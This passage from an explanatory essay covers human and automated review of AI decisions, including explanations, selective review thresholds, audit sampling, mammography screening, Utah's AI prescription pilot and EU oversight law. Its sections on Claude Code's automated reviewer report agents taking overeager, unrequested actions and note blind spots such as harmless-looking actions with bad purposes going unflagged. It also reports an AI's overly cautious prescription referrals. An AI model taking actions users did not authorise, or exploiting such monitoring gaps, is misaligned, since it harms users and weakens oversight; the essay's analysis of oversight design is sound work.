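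Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often without improving their overrides. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, but one group saw no explanations, a second saw relevant words such as "research" highlighted, and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she". The highlights showed words the AI had actually used, because the researchers had trained two models on different words and picked biographies on which both models agreed.

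Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw the gendered words overrode more recommendations than those who saw the relevant words, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. But accuracy was about the same in all three groups, between 57% and 59%, and neither kind of explanation improved the ratio of right to wrong overrides.

The design of the experiment helps explain this. Twelve of the 14 recommendations fitted the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers, and six of those 12 were wrong. Someone who rejected every stereotyped recommendation would have been right half the time. The highlighted words gave people good reason to distrust the model but no way to tell which answers were wrong.

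The extra overrides did make the errors fairer. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male professors. With the gendered words highlighted, the gap shrank to 9.7 points, because people made fewer such mistakes about women and more about men. An employer might value the smaller gap even though accuracy didn't improve, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped people find the model's mistakes.

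An explanation is more useful if it helps the reviewer check the particular answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The AI's stated confidence was a poor predictor of when people switched.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues went further in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) and withheld the AI's conclusion. People checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with different amounts of help from a fact-checking AI. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which this AI had low confidence, and its verdict was right for only about 60% of them.

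| What people saw | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly below 61.5% |

Showing people only the quotations helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. The AI chose the quotations, so they could have been one-sided, but a person who reads them can still reach a different conclusion from the AI's. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor misled people noticeably.

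In a later round, with raters who were more practised and better at the task, the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. An organisation that tests a display on new reviewers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

Hiding the verdict would be a mistake for most decisions of a 99% accurate AI. People who saw only search results and quotations disagreed with about 21% of the AI's right verdicts. If their answers replaced the AI's in the running example, they would correct 640 errors but make about 20,500 right decisions wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know the AI's answer can't take the AI's track record into account, and for such a system that is usually the best evidence. Jain and colleagues got their gain on cases where the AI was wrong 40% of the time, so its track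 record was weak evidence.

Even in such cases, people may mostly learn to agree with the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right but only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

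Another method in the same study split each question into parts and asked people about the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with reading long texts and searching for facts, but not at all with detecting deception. The researchers think this is because the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

### Withholding the AI's own account

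Claude Code's automated reviewer sees even less of the agent's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the commands it wants to run. Software withholds whatever the agent wrote about those actions, because the agent might argue, for example, that the user had already implicitly approved a deletion. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent read, since an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

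Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the reviewer also received the agent's messages and the material it had read, it did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the reviewer. When the reviewer received only the actions, it let the fewest dangerous ones through, but it also blocked things that users had clearly asked for. The test set had only 52 actions, so each one counts for about two percentage points, and Anthropic doesn't report how large the differences were.

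Withholding the agent's account also has drawbacks. If an agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. The reviewer also can't catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad purpose, so Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as a separate, complementary check. And the reviewer can misread the user's own words. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a reviewer might mistake a request to "clean up" a proposed code change for permission to overwrite the project's history.

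Anthropic limited the harm from wrong overrides by letting the agent try again. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Because a wrong override usually leads to just one more attempt, the reviewer can justifiably block on weaker suspicions than if each block ended the task. A physician with doubts about a prescription renewal could likewise send it back with a question instead of refusing it, provided the patient has enough pills left to wait.

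The case for withholding an AI's reasoning from human reviewers is weaker. Jain and colleagues' results support it, since people did best when they saw evidence without a verdict. But the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did better with the AI's step-by-step reasoning than without AI. The participants in the heart-sound study saw no reasoning, and the AI's one-word answers still misled them, so hiding the reasoning does little to protect reviewers who defer to the AI's answer.

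A person reviewing an agent's actions also needs more explanation than an AI reviewer does. A model can quickly read a long series of commands and work out their combined effect, but a person may need help understanding even one, such as the request to run setup.py. A separate system could describe the command's effects from the code, without reading the agent's reasons for running it. That system could make mistakes, and no experiment described here has tested this approach with human reviewers.

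Showing reviewers the information in stages may offer a compromise. A reviewer could first see the user's request and the effects of the proposed action, and judge whether the request justifies those effects. They could then open the agent's account to look for missing facts, such as where the agent found the name of the job. If the account changes their mind, they should be able to say which fact changed it and check that fact at its source.

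## Choosing which decisions a human reviews

However well an organisation designs its review screen, a person who checks every decision of a 99% accurate system spends nearly all their time on decisions that were already right, and will sometimes spoil one. *Selective review* sends only some decisions to a person, chosen by a rule. A typical version has four steps:

1. For each decision, the organisation estimates the chance that the AI is wrong and the harm an error would do.
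2. If the expected harm is above a threshold, the decision waits for a person.
3. All other decisions take effect at once.
4. Someone thoroughly checks a random sample, including decisions that took effect without review.

### Where to set the threshold

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule, known as *Chow's reject rule*, in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can leave a smudged letter for a person to read. If a wrong reading counts as a loss of 1 and leaving the letter to a person counts as a loss of $d$, the machine should leave it whenever its chance of being wrong is above $d$.

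Chow's rule gives every handover the same cost, but a reviewer can miss an error or spoil a right decision. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI is wrong in a particular case and $k$ the cost of the reviewer's time. As before, $C_m$ is the cost of a missed error and $C_s$ that of a spoiled right decision. Review is worthwhile if

$$q > \frac{f\,C_s + k}{h\,C_m + f\,C_s}$$

where $h$ and $f$ are the reviewer's catch rate and false override rate on cases of this kind. With a perfect reviewer ($h$ = 1, $f$ = 0), the threshold is $k/C_m$, which is Chow's rule again.

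The reviewer in the running example catches half of all errors and overrides 1% of right decisions. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and time is free, the threshold is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. Suppose that the 5,000 decisions about which the AI is least certain contain 600 of its 1,000 errors:

| | Least certain 5,000 | Other 95,000 | All 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
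| Share of decisions that are wrong | 12% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Errors corrected by review | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 44 | 946 | 990 |
| Net effect | +256 | −746 | −490 |

Having a human review only the 5% of decisions the AI is least certain about raises accuracy from 99% to about 99.3%, while having an equally skilled reviewer check every decision lowers it to 98.5% and takes twenty times as much work.

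The score that ranks the decisions doesn't have to be very good for this to work. Reviewing 5,000 decisions breaks even if they contain about 98 errors, only twice as many as a random 5,000 would. But the score has to improve as the AI does. An AI that is 99.9% accurate makes only 100 errors. Even if the 5,000 reviewed decisions included all 100, the reviewer would correct 50 errors and introduce 49 new ones. To get a clear benefit, the organisation would have to review a much smaller group, such as 500 decisions containing 60 of the errors.

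The table also assumes that the reviewer performs equally well on both groups. The low-prevalence effect suggests that the reviewer would catch a larger share of errors in the uncertain group, where 12% of decisions are wrong. But cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the reviewer. Reviewing the uncertain group would stop helping if the reviewer overrode more than 6.8% of the correct decisions in it.

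Time and severity can change the threshold a lot. In the invented example from earlier, a review costs 4 dollars and a spoiled decision leads to a 50-dollar phone call. If a missed error also costs 50 dollars, review is worthwhile only when the AI has at least an 18% chance of being wrong. Reviewing all 5,000 uncertain decisions would cost 20,000 dollars and save only 12,800. If a missed error would cause a 500,000-dollar injury, review is worthwhile even when the chance of that error is 1 in 50,000. An organisation that uses one confidence threshold for all its decisions will therefore review too many trivial ones and too few dangerous ones.

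### Who is more likely to be right

An AI's uncertainty doesn't show that a person would do better. If someone decided the 5,000 uncertain cases from scratch and was right 80% of the time, they would make 1,000 errors where the AI made 600. Research on *learning to defer* therefore trains a system to predict who is more likely to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) did early work on this. For equally costly errors, the ideal rule hands over case $x$ when

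$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) > P(\text{AI right} \mid x)$$

Under this rule, the AI can keep a case it is unsure about if people do even worse on such cases, and it can hand over a case it is fairly confident about. To learn the rule, the system needs records of what people decided on both kinds of case and what the right answers were. An organisation that has stopped showing people the confident cases no longer collects records of human decisions on those cases.

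A person can also review only part of a decision. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A language model scored all ten, a selection rule picked a few for human judgment, and a statistical model combined the human and model assessments to predict the paper's final review score. On about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, this method predicted scores about as well with 20–30% of the human information as with all of it.

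In a linear model, the value of asking a person about an aspect depends on how much it matters to the final score and how uncertain it remains given the AI's assessments, so an important aspect that the AI already judges well isn't worth a reviewer's time. Simple rules for choosing what to ask about worked about as well as elaborate ones.

Tan and colleagues treated the human assessments as correct and tried to predict reviewers' scores, so their experiment shows how to reproduce people's judgments with less human effort, but not how to correct them. Still, the idea could help in other reviews. Before Doctronic's AI recommends a renewal, it must complete eight checks, including drug interactions, allergies and recent changes in the patient's health. A physician with two minutes might do more good by checking one or two of these properly than by skimming all eight.

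### Errors the AI is sure about

Selective review misses the errors the AI makes confidently. In the running example, the AI is confident about 400 of its errors, so no one reviews them. Even if reviewers corrected every error in the uncertain cases, accuracy couldn't rise above 99.6%.

Many confident errors come from missing or wrong information. If a patient's pregnancy isn't in her chart, the AI may assign high confidence to a prescription renewal that would be right for everyone else with the same chart. When the Allegheny County tool's queries returned zeros, a family whose records failed to load looked like a family with no records. A confidence score calculated from the same data can't reveal either error.

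Some cases should therefore go to a person regardless of the AI's confidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic includes several triggers for this. A patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician. A physician also takes over if the system finds a newer prescription with a different dose in a pharmacy database. These triggers can catch errors the AI is sure about, but only if the patient, pharmacist or database has the fact the AI is missing.

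The damage an error could do is another reason to review a decision that is probably right. Claude Code's *auto mode*, in which an automated reviewer replaces most permission prompts, first sorts actions by the damage they could do. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project, go to the automated reviewer.

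Errors that are easy to undo can wait for a later check. If a bad edit stays in a project for a day, the user may lose some time, but if an agent publishes a password, deleting the post an hour later may not help. An organisation could apply the same principle to prescriptions by having a physician approve every renewal of drugs for which one mistake could do lasting harm.

### What an audit sample can prove

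An *audit sample* is a set of decisions that an organisation draws at random and checks thoroughly. It is the main way to learn about errors that neither the AI nor the reviewer noticed. In the running example, a sample of 3,000 from the 95,000 unreviewed decisions would contain about 13 errors. The organisation could then estimate that all 95,000 contained roughly 220 to 700 errors, which is a wide range, but it would have no estimate without the audit.

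Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random decisions are all right is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean cases | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Time at two minutes per case |
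|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 hours |

The figure in the last row is three times the number of decisions in the running example. So an organisation can't use audits to show that a disastrous error happens less than once in 100,000 decisions unless it makes a great many decisions and can spend years checking them. For such errors it has to rely on other safeguards, such as a fixed limit on doses or a physician's approval for particular drugs.

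The calculation also assumes that auditors find every error in the sample. If they find only half, they need 6,000 cases with no detected errors to support an error rate below 0.1%. Auditors are also looking for rare errors, so they can miss them for the same reasons reviewers do. They should have more time than reviewers, and preferably work out their own answer before seeing the AI's.

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers or auditors miss by planting known errors among the decisions they check. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of about 50%, the estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Real errors from earlier audits are probably the best ones to plant, since invented errors may be too obvious. The organisation also has to make sure that no planted error takes effect if a reviewer approves it.

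Rechecking past overrides takes much less work. In the running example, reviewing the 5,000 uncertain cases produces 344 overrides, so someone could recheck all of them and find that 300 were right and 44 wrong. To calculate the catch rate, they would also have to check some of the 4,656 decisions that the reviewer accepted. A random sample of 500 would contain about 32 errors, enough to roughly estimate the 300 that the reviewer missed.

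Doctronic's published results show why it matters to check both the renewals a physician approves and those the physician holds back. The second opinions that raised its figure from 91% to 97% covered only renewals that the first physician had held back, so they could not have lowered it. Second physicians would probably have objected to some of the approved renewals too if they had reviewed them.

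### Reading mammograms by risk

The best evidence for letting an AI decide how much human attention a case gets comes from breast screening. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden, compared this with having an AI give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, with the AI's marks available.

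The new arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also include *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This is good evidence that the new arrangement was no worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

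Interval cancers provide a useful check that doesn't depend on the software or the radiologists. If both clear a mammogram that shows a growing tumour, the woman will often develop symptoms before her next screening. An employer who wrongly rejects an applicant gets no similar sign of the mistake.

In PRAIM, a study of about 463,000 women in Germany published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, software checked radiologists' decisions. It labelled more than half of the mammograms in the AI group as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for more tests. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups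 may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments didn't remove.

In both studies, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results support moving human attention from low-risk to high-risk cases but don't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk ones. The screening software also differs from a 99% accurate yes-or-no system because it only directed the radiologists' attention and left the decision to them.

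### How Utah plans to relax review

Utah's prescription pilot combines selective review with a gradual reduction in checks. In the first five months, Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to physicians. If that share stays the same in the last phase, when physicians will also check 5–10% of the AI's renewals, they will still see about a third of all requests.

The pilot hasn't reached that stage. In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) says that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in each phase before the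 next one begins. The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its section on the phases sets no minimum score. Legion's psychiatric pilot, by contrast, has to reach 98% and then 99% agreement.

Even if 250 patients go through the first phase without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. If the next 1,000 patients also had none, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the second phase checks only 10% of cases, which conflicts with the agreement. If only 10% are checked, those 100 or so patients would add very little to what the first phase showed.

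The phases are also based on the total number of patients, not the number per drug. Doctronic's list had 191 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and some drugs may reach the second phase before a physician has checked any of their renewals. The list attached to the agreement includes both vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner, and they follow the same schedule even though an error with apixaban could cause serious bleeding. A more cautious plan would keep full review for apixaban until physicians had checked a good number of its renewals, and relax review sooner for vitamin D.

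In the last phase, the number of renewals matters more than the percentage checked. If Doctronic handled 500 renewals a month, a 5% sample would be 25 cases a month, and a year without errors in the sample would support only the claim that the error rate is below 1%. At 10,000 renewals a month, the same percentage would support a rate below 0.05%. For a programme that starts small, a minimum number of audited cases would be a better rule than a percentage.

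A change to the software can also make earlier results out of date. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals to be overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. This might well be an improvement, because patients would get their medicine sooner, but the extra approvals would come from cases the AI had previously referred to physicians, which the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover. In a commentary cited in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello raises the related concern that once regulators have accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny.

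Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. They pointed to side effects and drug interactions that might be missed at renewal. The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That reason will no longer apply once the second phase begins, so the state will need evidence that the AI is safe without a physician's prior approval.

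Later pilots suggest that Utah has responded to some of this criticism. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the review of Nolla's acne prescriptions, and that two other new pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Nolla's first phase covers only 100 patients, so even if reviewers find no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. But Nolla can prescribe only eight creams and gels, so its errors should usually be much less harmful.

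### From permission prompts to an automated reviewer

Anthropic made a bigger change when it replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a second AI system. It introduced this feature, called auto mode, as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for most individual and team plans in August. The second AI system checks an action in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information, reasons in writing, and makes the final decision.

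Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the 52 overeager ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% and missed 6.6%. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 actions were dangerous and that these rates held:

| | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
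|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 934 | 66 | 8,415 |
| Both stages | 830 | 170 | 396 |

The second stage lets through 104 more dangerous actions but avoids about 8,000 wrong blocks. With both stages, the catch rate is about 207 times the false override rate, more than twice the break-even ratio for a 99% accurate system. The paid testers in Anthropic's other experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the two catch rates aren't directly comparable because the commands came from different tests.

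The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it rests on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Dangerous actions are probably also much rarer than 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, the reviewer would stop 83 dangerous actions and block about 400 harmless ones in 100,000 actions, so most of its blocks would be wrong. That may still be worthwhile, because after a wrong block the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

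In later tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the reviewer's miss rate in ordinary use.

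Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Claude had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiments, but it is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model judged the harm. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

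If no person is available to take over after repeated blocks, the program stops. At the measured rate of mistaken blocks, an agent that takes only harmless actions would reach the session limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, so an early handover is a sign that something is wrong. But only blocks trigger a handover, so if the reviewer keeps approving an agent's dangerous actions, no person hears about them.

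Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones real customers depend on. When it introduced auto mode, it wrote that someone who carefully approves every action might be worse off with the automated reviewer. The advice is sensible, but users can follow it only if they can tell in advance which tasks are high-stakes.

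### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

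Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the figures, but so do other explanations. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default at the time, and the study acknowledges that part of the change may just reflect users adjusting the settings to their taste (*measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, copy published by The Greek Courier, 2026).

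More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. People interrupted Claude to supply missing information or a correction 32% of the time, but 17% of the time they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't report how many harmful actions users stopped or missed, so we can't calculate the share they caught.

An interruption can stop an agent halfway through rewriting the wrong file, but it often comes too late if a single command deletes a database. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Interrupting an agent therefore works best as a form of supervision when something else blocks irreversible actions.

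In another form of selective review, the agent decides when to involve a person. Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest ones. This approach has the same weakness as a confidence score, because an agent that mistakenly treats an action as permitted has no reason to ask.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test it blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as at the start. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent and its reviewer each misjudge 1% of actions, so the agent makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 actions. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would also misjudge about 10 of those 1,000 actions. With a correlation of 0.60, the formula from earlier gives about 600.

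Shi and colleagues measured that correlation between Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, so using a reviewer from another developer may not solve the problem. Their tasks were unusually hard for models, and the correlation could be much lower for ordinary commands. It could also be higher when both systems come from the same developer, as in Claude Code, whose reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic tested it.

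In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer saw the danger but misjudged the user's consent. This looks like an error that the agent could share, because both can misread a request in the same way. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Giving the reviewer different information may help more than using a different model. An agent might try to delete a database on the mistaken assumption that only one person uses it. A reviewer with only the agent's information will probably agree, but one that can look up who else uses the database can catch the mistake, even if it is the same model. The improvement after Apollo's tests supports this, since it came mainly from giving the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting.

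Doctronic faces the same question. Its agreement with Utah provides for a language model to check every patient conversation, in addition to the samples that physicians review. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, the conversation will look fine to that model. A pharmacist who has just dispensed the medicine is much more likely to notice the omission.

Errors that an agent and its reviewer share are hard to count because someone first has to notice them. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If the agent and the reviewer had both treated an unauthorised deletion as authorised and nobody had objected, the test would not have included it. To find such cases, people would have to randomly sample the actions that the reviewer allowed and ask the users what they had wanted.

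## Reasons for human decision that accuracy does not settle

Even if an organisation could prove that its AI makes better decisions without a reviewer, many people would still want a human involved. They may want a person to check each decision before it takes effect, a person to answer for it, or people to be able to stop or correct the system. Suppose Doctronic's AI refuses to renew a woman's blood-pressure tablets. If a physician checks each decision, he sees the refusal before she does. If a person answers for the decision, she can reach someone who will listen to her, explain the refusal and reverse it if it was wrong. If people can stop the system, someone can switch it off when it starts refusing everyone who takes those tablets.

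An organisation can have any one of these without the others. A physician who approves 200 renewals a day may be unable to explain most of them and have no power to withdraw the software. A regulator can suspend the software without reading any renewals. So even if somebody must answer for the decisions, it doesn't follow that somebody must check them all, and evidence that checking lowers accuracy doesn't justify removing the power to suspend the system.

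### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and migration. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

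- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to look at every decision. A recital to the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to helping people decide "if, when and how to intervene", which allows them to choose not to. But oversight must also match the system's risks and autonomy, so an organisation might find that some dangerous uses need case-by-case approval.

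Article 14's duty on automation bias is weak. Developers must enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent it. The article also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch or how many correct decisions they change to wrong ones.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to the recital, one of them may be the system's operator. The rule applies to every match, but nobody has to check the people the system failed to recognise. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate.

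Two checks make sense here because face matches can be far less reliable than the decisions in the running example. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that Detroit's police chief put his department's facial recognition error rate at 96%. If 96 of 100 matches are wrong, a reviewer can reject many matches and still stop more false ones than true ones. Suppose each checker rejects half of the false matches and 1% of the true ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they stop 75% of the false matches and about 2% of the true ones. If both trust the system and look at the same blurred photograph, the second check will add much less.

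These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems covered by the Act's Annex III, in fields such as employment and education, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

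The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies and comes closer to requiring a person in every decision. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as an automatic loan refusal would. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In both of these cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

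Unless an exception applies, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to take part in every significant decision about people. European data-protection authorities have said that this involvement must be more than a "token gesture", so the article can amount to a requirement that a human review each such decision. It does not cover whether a programmer should approve each command of a coding agent.

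Some guidance on what counts as a real review works poorly for accurate systems. Green notes that several documents warn that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat the decisions as fully automated. With a 99% accurate system, a reviewer who overrode 5% of decisions to prove their independence would lower accuracy to 96% at best. A better test would be whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to disagree.

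The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped that change, according to the digital-rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October, the Council announced an agreed position on the wider package in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

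### Someone to hear an appeal

Someone who has lost a benefit or been refused a loan usually wants to know why and to have a chance to say what the decision left out. Hearing that the system is right 99 times in 100 doesn't help much. A public authority that uses its power against you arguably owes you reasons specific to your case, whether or not giving them makes its decisions more accurate on average.

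Checking every decision in advance does little to meet this demand. Suppose a reviewer accepts a refusal because the system is nearly always right. As the previous sections showed, that may be the most accurate choice. But if the applicant asks for the reason, the reviewer can honestly say only that the system is usually right. To give a better answer, somebody has to work out whether the applicant's circumstances justify the refusal.

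An appeal gives a person that task only when somebody asks for it. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions in the running example are refusals, and 500 of these are wrong. Half of the people who were wrongly refused appeal, as do a tenth of those who were rightly refused:

| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 19,500 |
| Appealed | 250 | 1,950 |
| Overturned by the usual reviewer (*h* = 50%, *f* = 1%) | 125 | about 20 |

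The reviewer reads 2,200 cases instead of 100,000, for a net gain of about 105 right decisions instead of a net loss of 490. An appeal is selective review in which the person affected chooses the case. That person may also supply a fact the system never had, so the reviewer may well catch more than half the errors.

Appeals have serious gaps, though. In this example, 250 people who were wrongly refused never appeal. Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that a remedy can come too late to prevent the harm. An organisation can reduce both problems by telling people plainly how to appeal and by continuing a benefit or prescription until somebody has heard the case. Audits have to find the 500 errors in people's favour, because somebody who wrongly receives a loan is unlikely to complain.

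Some decisions need a person because they involve more than a prediction. A judge may have to weigh the risk that a defendant will miss court against what jail would do to his children, and no record of past cases contains the right answer. This is a reason for a person to make every such decision rather than approve a system's choice, since reading a recommendation for two minutes and signing it gives the defendant little individual consideration.

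Green suggests sorting decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would leave it mainly or entirely to the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, he would have people make it, with help from an algorithm only where research shows a benefit. Most prescription renewals presumably need little discretion, while most sentencing decisions need a lot.

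### False security and misplaced blame

Green is best known for a broader critique of oversight rules, in which he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, for reasons covered in earlier sections, and that the policies therefore do harm by making bad algorithms look safe.

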